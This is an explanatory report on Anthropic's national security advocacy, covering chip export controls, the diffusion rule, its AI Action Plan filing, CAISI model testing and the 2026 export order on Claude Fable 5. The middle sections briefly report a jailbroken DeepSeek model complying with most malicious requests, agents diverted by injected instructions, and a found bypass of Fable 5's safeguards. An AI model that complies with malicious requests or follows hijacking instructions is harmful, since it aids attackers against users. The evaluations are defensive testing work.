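# Anthropic's National Security Policy Advocacy: Export Controls and the AI Action Plan

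## Who speaks for Anthropic on national security, and which rules are in dispute?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wants the US government to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. It also wants the government to build its own ability to test AI models for national security risks, and to have federal agencies help leading AI labs protect their models from theft.

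Anthropic (2025) put all three positions to the Trump administration in a filing of 6 March 2025. The filing answered a request for information that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had issued the month before, seeking public ideas for the administration's AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Google, and several think tanks and trade groups also responded before the 15 March deadline, according to Just Security. Anthropic's second filing that spring, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), went to the Commerce Department on 29 April and dealt only with the "diffusion rule". The Biden administration had published this rule in its last days, setting worldwide limits on AI chip exports.

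### The people

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the company's case to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he was coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House staff for foreign and defence policy, from 2021 to 2025. There he led the development of policy on export controls, which ban or require a licence for the sale of specified goods and technology abroad. He also handled diplomacy on the controls with Japan, South Korea, India, the European Union and others. The two sets of rules that matter most here, the October 2022 controls on China and the diffusion rule, both date from the Biden years. Critics charge that former officials now defend their own policy from inside the company.

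Tarun Chhabra's public biographies do not give the date he joined Anthropic. He was in the job by 4 September 2025, when he recorded the ChinaTalk interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He still held it in February 2026, according to *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution*, a note from the USCC, the congressional commission on China. Nothing ties him to the filings of March and April 2025. Neither filing names an author, so it is best to attribute both to the company.

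Others were speaking for Anthropic by then. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, praised the diffusion rule's approach in a January 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Anthropic's support for the rule was thus public while the administration Chhabra had served in was still in office. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, the head of policy, testified before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He told members that the United States can win the race to build powerful AI but also has to get safety right (Clark, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Since August 2026 the company has also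 had a global affairs chief, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose job includes relations with the US government, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

In his Senate statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) wrote that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to keep America's lead, a criticism that covers his own time in that administration.

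On 27 August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Its stated work is to find uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, to deepen partnerships with government, and to support industry standards for national security work. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* has the full list of eleven members:

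- the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester;
- Patrick Shanahan, acting defence secretary in Trump's first term;
- David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA;
- Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency;
- Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, who ran the nuclear weapons agency under Trump and Biden respectively;
- Christopher Fonzone, a former senior Justice Department lawyer;
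- Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, who advised congressional leaders of opposite parties and now sit on the congressional China commission;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and is also a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The announcement gives the council no part in deciding what Anthropic asks of the government, and both spring filings came months before the council existed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* suggests that Anthropic recruited insiders to secure hardware and "policy headroom". That may be the motive, but it is inferred from the council's membership and is not evidence that the council has shaped a position on chips.

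### Chips and licences

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train a model, chips repeatedly run data through it, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly. To run the finished model, chips use the weights to calculate an answer for each user, a small piece of text at a time. Both jobs require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, and an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does much of it in parallel. This processing power is usually called compute. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model and serve more people. For that reason, *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, from IAPS, another think tank, describes compute as a bottleneck for every major AI company.

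In its April comment, Anthropic also cites scaling laws, under which a model's performance depends on its size, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it. By the company's figures, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

Training a model can involve running it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and its developer strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The model has to run to produce those attempts, so a chip that is mediocre at initial training can still help build a better model if it generates text quickly. Anthropic made this argument in March 2025 about the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for sale to China.

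An export licence is the government's permission for a particular sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need one and for which destinations. Officials judge each exporter's application under a policy that BIS has announced beforehand. If the policy is a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect to get the licence. A presumption of denial means automatic refusal in practice, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS. BIS can also write licence exceptions, which let a seller ship without applying if the sale meets set conditions.

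In October 2022 the Biden administration used this machinery to restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The first Trump administration had already limited sales to Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC, and had pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Chhabra testified that the 2022 controls broadened those restrictions considerably. He told ChinaTalk that officials were already thinking a lot about the development of language models, but that people could most easily grasp that such chips go into computers that model nuclear weapons. He said the chips were used that way, but not at a scale where export controls would make much difference.

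A year later BIS tightened the technical test. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) explains how it works. A chip's "total processing performance", or TPP, is its advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. For an H100 that is 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831. The October 2023 rule barred the sale to China of any data-centre chip with a TPP above 4,800. It also barred any chip above a set level of performance for its size, so that sellers could not avoid the first limit by dividing the same computing power among smaller chips. The H100 far exceeded both limits, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within them.

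Buyers in other countries could still resell chips to China, and Chinese firms could still rent computing power in data centres abroad. The Biden administration first responded, also in 2023, by requiring licences for exports to several more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to the Carnegie Endowment commentary, the Emirati company G42 got its chips only after months of talks, during which it sold its holdings in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. Officials did not think they could repeat that process country by country.

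### How the diffusion rule worked

BIS published the rule on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. They never had to, because the bureau under Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The starting point was a licence requirement for advanced AI chips everywhere in the world. What a buyer could get without trouble then depended on where the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. The law firm behind Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) lists the groups, which most commentators call tiers:

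- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. Companies from these countries could buy without limit for use there.
- **Tier 3** was 23 countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. Applications met a presumption of denial, and so did those of Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.
- **Tier 2** was everyone else. India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland shared the category with Yemen.

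Nearly all the novelty lay in Tier 2, where there were several ways to buy chips:

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit | Counts towards the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases without a licence | About 1,700 H100s per customer per calendar year | No |
| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, after an agreement with Washington | About 100,000 H100s per country through 2027 | Yes |
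| "National" trusted status | About 320,000 H100s per company in one country by the end of 2027 | No |
| "Universal" trusted status, for Tier 1 companies | 7 percent of the company's AI compute in any one Tier 2 country | No |

The round numbers are converted from limits BIS set in TPP: 790 million per country, or 49,901 H100s, and 26.9 million for small purchases, or 1,699 H100s. Because the country cap was fixed in TPP, it would have allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. CSIS calculates that it would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The cap was not annual, so a country that used up its share in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more. BIS would have reviewed licence applications with a presumption of approval up to the cap and a policy of denial beyond it.

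To double its cap, a government had to sign an agreement aligning its export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with Washington's, according to the rule's White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The exemption for small purchases was meant for universities, hospitals and similar buyers, and according to the White House it covered the overwhelming majority of chip orders. Anthropic's filings describe it as a threshold of about $40 million, below which single orders go ahead without review. The limit actually applied to each customer's total for the year, and the buyer had to notify BIS. This kept one company from splitting a large purchase into many small ones, but a smuggler could still split one among a dozen shell companies, and Patel and colleagues expected smugglers to do this. They also noted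 that the exemption loosened controls for much of the Middle East and Central Asia, where any purchase had previously needed a licence.

Trusted status was the way for companies to build at scale. Applicants had to satisfy the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy on matters such as cybersecurity, staff vetting and dependence on Chinese suppliers. Companies with universal status also had to keep at least three quarters of their AI compute in Tier 1 countries, and American ones had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already met both requirements comfortably.

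The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. Companies from Tier 1 countries could still receive such weights almost anywhere outside Tier 3, subject to security requirements. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, were exempt, and the threshold for closed models would rise automatically as open models grew stronger. According to the Carnegie Endowment commentary, no existing model met the threshold in January 2025, and GPT-4 and its contemporaries were about a factor of ten below it.

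### "Powerful AI"

Anthropic's filings both rest on a forecast about what the company calls powerful AI, which they define by the same four properties. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It could use every interface available to a person doing digital work, including text, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It could reason through a complex task on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It could also act on the physical world by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

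In its March filing, Anthropic expected such systems "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and it repeated the date in its April comment. Its estimates were not entirely consistent, however. Anthropic wrote "late 2026 or early 2027" in its web announcement of the March filing, as did Clark in testimony in June. Elsewhere in the April comment, the company wrote that powerful AI could be only 18 to 36 months away, which means between the end of October 2026 and the end of April 2028.

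## What did Anthropic ask for in the AI Action Plan, and what did the government adopt?

Anthropic asked the Trump administration to act in six areas. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, at least partly adopted its proposals in each one. The administration kept the government's model-testing body, backed faster permits for power and data centres, and pushed federal agencies to use more AI. It did not adopt Anthropic's suggestion that testing might one day become compulsory.

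The first half of Anthropic's ten-page filing of 6 March 2025 is about national security and covers government testing of AI models, export controls and the security of AI labs. The second half, on "American prosperity", covers energy, federal use of AI and economic data. Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive during Trump's term and presented all six areas as preparation for it.

### Government testing

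Anthropic wanted the federal government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, foreign or domestic, for its national security uses and misuses. It made four requests:

- keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's model-testing office, and build on the voluntary agreements the office had signed with AI companies, including Anthropic;
- direct NIST, the federal standards body that housed the institute, to develop national security evaluations together with the intelligence agencies, the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and the developers;
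- give the testers classified computing, both in the cloud and on government premises;
- hire a team that combines national security knowledge with technical expertise in AI.

Anthropic wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the law should require developers like itself to test for them. The government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence. Anthropic did not say how strong the evidence would have to be or who would judge it. It also did not say whether a developer would have to hold back a model that did badly, so as written, a company could run the required test and release the model whatever the result.

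OpenAI's submission, a week later, raised two subjects that Anthropic did not raise in March. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies that worked with the federal government would get relief from state AI laws, and it asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted material.

Anthropic's evidence came from two models. In its own tests, Anthropic found "concerning improvements" in the capacity of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to support parts of biological weapons development. It wrote that voluntary exercises with the US and British AI institutes had confirmed this. The filing contains no scores but refers readers to the model's technical report. The footnote for the joint exercises cites the 2024 launch announcement of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

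The other model was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. Anthropic did not think R1 itself had dangerous capabilities, but in early tests the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious.

Neither finding is very alarming alone, because Claude was becoming more capable but had safeguards, and R1 would answer but lacked the knowledge to be dangerous. The worry is a later open-weight model that combines Claude's ability with R1's compliance, because no developer can recall weights once people have downloaded them. This is a good reason for the government to test foreign models soon after release, but a weaker one for a testing mandate, which would bind American companies and not DeepSeek.

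### Lab security, energy, procurement and data

Chip controls make lab security more important, because Chinese developers who cannot buy the chips to train a leading model have more reason to steal one. Anthropic warned that a single theft could seriously damage the whole export control regime.

Anthropic therefore asked for classified and unclassified channels for labs and intelligence agencies to share information about threats, and for faster security clearances for people in the industry. It wanted the agencies to treat foreign AI development as a top priority. It also wanted NIST to write new physical and cyber security standards for the computing clusters that train and run models, and standards for "confidential computing", which keeps weights and user data encrypted even while chips are processing them. Procurement rules would give companies that sold AI to the government incentives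 to improve their security.

Anthropic projected that by 2027, training one frontier model would need computing clusters that draw about five gigawatts. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by then, with faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines and the use of federal land. It argued that without this, American developers might move abroad for cheap power and expose their models to theft or foreign pressure.

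On procurement, Anthropic asked the administration to identify every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work. Anthropic sells AI systems, so it had a commercial interest in this request. For economic data, it suggested that the Census Bureau add questions about AI to its surveys of businesses and of how Americans use their time. It also wanted the White House to work with Congress on how AI might change the tax base.

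### The Action Plan compared

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. Anthropic wrote the same day that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own.

| Anthropic's request | What the Action Plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and strengthen government testing | Support for the renamed institute's evaluations of frontier models for national security risks | Adopted |
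| Compulsory testing if evidence of critical risk appears | No such requirement | Absent |
| Tighter chip controls | Support for denying adversaries advanced compute, in the same month that the administration reversed its ban on H20 sales to China | Partly adopted |
| Export controls on certain model weights | No such controls | Absent |
| Help for labs against theft | Cooperation between security agencies and developers to protect AI systems | Partly adopted |
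| 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Faster permits for energy and data centres, without the target | Partly adopted |
| Wider federal use of AI | Work by the White House budget office on obstacles to adoption, and new procurement standards | Adopted |
| Better economic data | Studies of AI's effect on work, mainly from data that agencies already collect | Partly adopted |

The overlap does not show that Anthropic changed the administration's mind. On energy, Anthropic was asking for more of an existing policy; in March it had praised Trump for making energy supply a priority from his first day in office. Its influence is also hard to separate from that of the other companies and groups that responded.

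Anthropic's two complaints about the plan were the H20 reversal and the lack of a requirement that leading developers report publicly on their safety tests and on how they manage catastrophic risks. It preferred a single national standard for this reporting, but opposed any attempt to stop states from legislating if the federal government failed to act. It openly disagreed with OpenAI about state laws.

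### Misuse and accidents

Some readers who care about AI safety disliked what the March filing left out. One commenter on a LessWrong repost of Anthropic's announcement complained that the recommendations were all about misuse and beating China, with nothing about accidents. The commenter wrote that things could go wrong without any evil person, and that the remedy might be to change what companies build instead of only testing it afterwards.

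The text mostly supports this. The testing section is about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the security section is about thieves and hostile states. The one exception is the last of eight requests on lab security, in which Anthropic proposed that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study what security requirements might become appropriate "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act largely on their own. Controlling a model is different from protecting it against thieves, so the phrase suggests that Anthropic had loss of control in mind. "Nothing" is therefore slightly too strong, but Anthropic asked only for a study and did not explain why such models might be hard to control.

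The White House's AI Action Plan prioritized research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), systems for controlling AI, and making models robust against attack. Anthropic had not asked for any of these in March, but it praised all three in July.

### The institute becomes CAISI

Anthropic's first request was to preserve the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of NIST and continued to test models under voluntary agreements. The Action Plan then directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

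CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies.

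The largest gap in ability was in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in safeguards was much larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. In a separate simulated test, AI agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

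These results agree with Anthropic's warning about R1 but do not replicate it, because CAISI tested a later version and used a jailbreak, whereas Anthropic had reported compliance with plainly worded questions. A compliance rate also doesn't show whether the answers would have helped an attacker. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights on its own machines. It could not do this with closed models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose developers may run extra filters around them. Those filters could account for part of the difference between 94 and 8 percent. The unfiltered model is still the relevant one for someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights.

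Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Anthropic had asked for a less partisan body that could warn the government about dangerous capabilities in any model. CAISI has also done some of that work. It later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and NIST reported that the model was behind the leading American models on cybersecurity and software tasks but ahead of earlier open-weight models.

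It is doubtful that CAISI has the staff and equipment to test every leading model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect unless CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every release. CAISI currently relies partly on the companies it tests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026), Anthropic promised government testers early access to models, help from its technical staff and "a significant compute allocation". It made those promises at the end of a dispute in which the government had forced two of its models off the market.

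### Export controls on Anthropic's own models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that used it to find and fix software weaknesses.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading lab's models. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models,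 and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after five that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the requirement the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

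The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It called the bypass narrow and argued that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

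An official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quoted a senior official who blamed the company's response to the concerns. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the previous October, called the issue serious but easy to resolve.

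Anthropic and the administration also had a history of mistrust. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply chain risk. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that Anthropic then added about 50 organisations to the 111 the government had approved for access to an earlier Mythos model. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

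Anthropic has the better case on the flaw itself. It made a specific claim that others can check by running the same tests on other models, and the government has published no evidence against that claim. But Anthropic had told the public for months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Officials who believed that had reason to be alarmed when a major investor reported a way past those safeguards.

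Anthropic trained a new filter that it says stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

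### Weights and access

In March 2025, Anthropic also recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", without defining which ones. The June order on Fable 5 was very different, because the model's users never receive its weights, only answers from a computer that Anthropic controls. Tech Policy Press described what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards and out of the developer's reach.

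That distinction also matters in law. Under the "deemed export" rule, the government treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering someone's questions is probably not a release of the technology behind the answers. The government would probably reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a vast number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of doing this. The essay's reading is still more persuasive, because the Commerce Department has previously held that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

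The abandoned diffusion rule would have provided a public category for controls on model weights. Without it, the administration relied on a private letter to a single company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad. Anthropic had sought to keep weights away from adversaries, but the order cut off allies, foreign residents of the United States and, in practice, Americans as well. Anthropic's proposal and the order both rest on the premise that a sufficiently capable model is a security asset whose spread the government may restrict, which Anthropic had argued since 2025.

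### From testing to a power to stop training

Anthropic supported government power over releases in principle. On 10 June 2026, two days before the order, it had asked Congress to require independent safety testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if their developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. It named four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. Including the last two addressed much of the LessWrong complaint, though 15 months later.

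In his accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributed the urgency to the mismatch between AI and politics. He wrote that four years earlier, models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they did most of the programming at the big AI companies. Congress has begun to respond. In July, two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

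On 30 November Amodei asked for considerably more than Anthropic had in March 2025, when it wanted the government to learn how to test models and then decide whether testing should be compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training before a model is finished. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

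The proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His plan for slowing down therefore includes safety talks with China, but also depends on keeping the export controls in place.

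## Why does Anthropic want tight chip controls, and how have its demands grown?

Anthropic wants tight chip controls because it believes computing power is the one major ingredient of advanced AI that China cannot make enough of. In early 2025 it mainly wanted to limit who could buy American chips. By the summer of 2026 it also wanted the government to restrict chipmaking tools, stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad, and act against the copying of American models.

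### The compute argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models become more capable as developers use more compute.
2. China has the talent and energy to compete with the United States, but not the compute.
3. The most important years of the competition are close.
4. Denying China chips now therefore keeps the United States ahead when it matters most.

In a January 2025 essay, shortly after DeepSeek came close to the leading American models at lower cost, Amodei estimated that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought such AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have these models, at least for a while. He concluded that DeepSeek's success made export controls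 more important.

Anthropic's April 2025 comment cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as part of its evidence that China was short of chips. Liang had called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint. He also said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power to get the same results, or up to four times as much counting their less efficient use of data.

The comment also compares chips by performance per watt, and finds that Huawei's Ascend 910C achieves half as much as Nvidia's GB200. This gap matters less for China because it has plenty of electricity. Chhabra testified that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. A country with spare power can run inefficient chips if it can make enough of them, and the stronger evidence of China's disadvantage is that it can't. According to the comment,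 only 20 percent of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects, a share that had not improved since 2020. Chhabra estimated that production of American-designed chips was probably a hundred times China's production.

Anthropic's figures on growth come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models. Since late 2021, American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese labs about threefold. If both rates continued, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would multiply by about 1.7 (5/3) each year, and by about 4.6 over three years.

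If the two countries start with equal compute, then after three years, Chinese labs whose compute triples each year would need about 17 more months to reach the level American labs already had. The delay in ability could well be shorter, since Chinese labs can also improve their methods or learn from American models.

These growth rates are early 2025 estimates, and Epoch called its figure for one Chinese model "speculative". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, has newer numbers, but they measure chip production. It cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4 percent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, which would double Nvidia's advantage in a year. But Chinese developers also use American chips, so their real disadvantage is smaller. The paper also includes an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute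 as China's AI sector, provided that Washington tightens its controls.

### Why the timing matters

In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025), Amodei and Pottinger predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. Anthropic went further in its April comment, arguing that the first nation to build powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". It added that controls would take effect gradually, because they would hold China at a fixed level of technology while American chips improved. It cited an estimate that by 2027, training a model on the older chips that the rules allowed could cost ten times as much as on current ones.

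Anthropic has since softened the claim about a decisive advantage. In its May 2026 paper, it described an ongoing contest and wrote that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. That makes a lead in 2027 or 2028 less final than the April comment implied. But Anthropic also argued that an early lead might grow, because labs with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. This cycle should speed up as AI models do more of the research themselves.

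Anthropic has two main reasons for wanting the United States to lead China in AI. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI to strengthen its military and to automate repression, which has always depended on human enforcers. It also expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety work. In its view, a large lead would give Washington more influence in talks with Beijing about AI safety.

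In its April comment, Anthropic also sought to keep data centres in the United States. It argued that there were not enough chips and power equipment to build both at home and abroad in the near term. It warned that without controls, America could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. This is why it supported a rule that limited sales to friendly countries as well as to China. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, as one of the American developers competing for scarce chips.

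### The requests of 2025

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the government to control the H20. The administration restricted the chip the next month, and Anthropic praised the decision in its April comment. By then Chinese companies had placed orders for 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion.

Anthropic wanted the diffusion rule to allow more chips for Tier 2 countries with secure data centres, but to be stricter with countries at high risk of smuggling. Those countries would have to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. The rule already offered larger allowances to countries that signed agreements, but Anthropic wanted to make agreements compulsory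 for these high-risk countries.

Anthropic also wanted to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s on purchases without a licence. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the company's summary of the comment, warned that buyers could avoid scrutiny by making several purchases just below the limit. Thirty orders of 1,700 chips, at about $40 million each, would supply 51,000 chips for $1.2 billion, enough to fill a 50,000-chip data centre.

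Since each customer had only one such allowance a year, a smuggler unwilling to wait for the next year's allowance would need about 30 front companies. A limit of 500 chips would raise that number to 100. Anthropic did not propose a specific limit and left the choice to the End-User Review Committee, a four-member government body.

Finally, Anthropic asked for more money for BIS to enforce the controls. It also asked the administration to keep the rule in force during any revision, because it feared that a pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips.

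| Request in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control the H20 | The administration restricted it in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July |
| Keep the diffusion rule in force | BIS gave up enforcement in May 2025 and formally removed most of the rule in November 2026 |
| Compulsory agreements with high-risk countries | No such requirement, but BIS now requires licences for five more countries |
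| Lower the 1,700-chip exemption | The exemption never took effect |
| More money for BIS | Anthropic was still asking for larger enforcement budgets in May 2026 |
| Export restrictions on certain model weights | BIS removed its category for model weights in November 2026 |

BIS abandoned the diffusion rule within weeks of Anthropic's comment. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the bureau's reasons were the burden on industry, damage to relations with countries in the "second tier", and harm to American innovation. Anthropic's comment focused on China and smuggling and addressed none of these concerns at length.

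### Equipment, remote access and the H200

Chhabra's testimony of 2 December 2025 considerably widened the company's demands. On chips, he praised the administration for refusing to sell China Nvidia's Blackwell generation and urged it to refuse "H200-class chips" from any manufacturer too.

He called chipmaking equipment America's most durable leverage. China can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a full set of machines would let it make its own for years, and the machines are exceptionally hard to copy. He wanted allies to match American controls, and he wanted more of the restrictions to cover all of China instead of named factories. He also wanted to cut off components and servicing for advanced Chinese chip plants and bar American plants from using Chinese tools.

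Chhabra then turned to remote access, which lets a Chinese company rent chips in another country instead of importing them, or use an American model instead of developing its own. He asked Congress and the administration to consider barring companies headquartered in China from using the leading American models. Anthropic had already stopped serving such companies in September, so an industry-wide rule would have made its competitors give up that business too.

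His last proposal was a set of voluntary standards for "trusted AI", which the United States would develop with its allies. Developers would test models before release and publish the results. Chhabra expected this to make allied countries prefer American models, which would also benefit Anthropic.

The administration rejected his advice on the H200 later that month. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar et al., 2026), President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the chip to approved Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, and the government negotiated a 25 percent share of the revenue.

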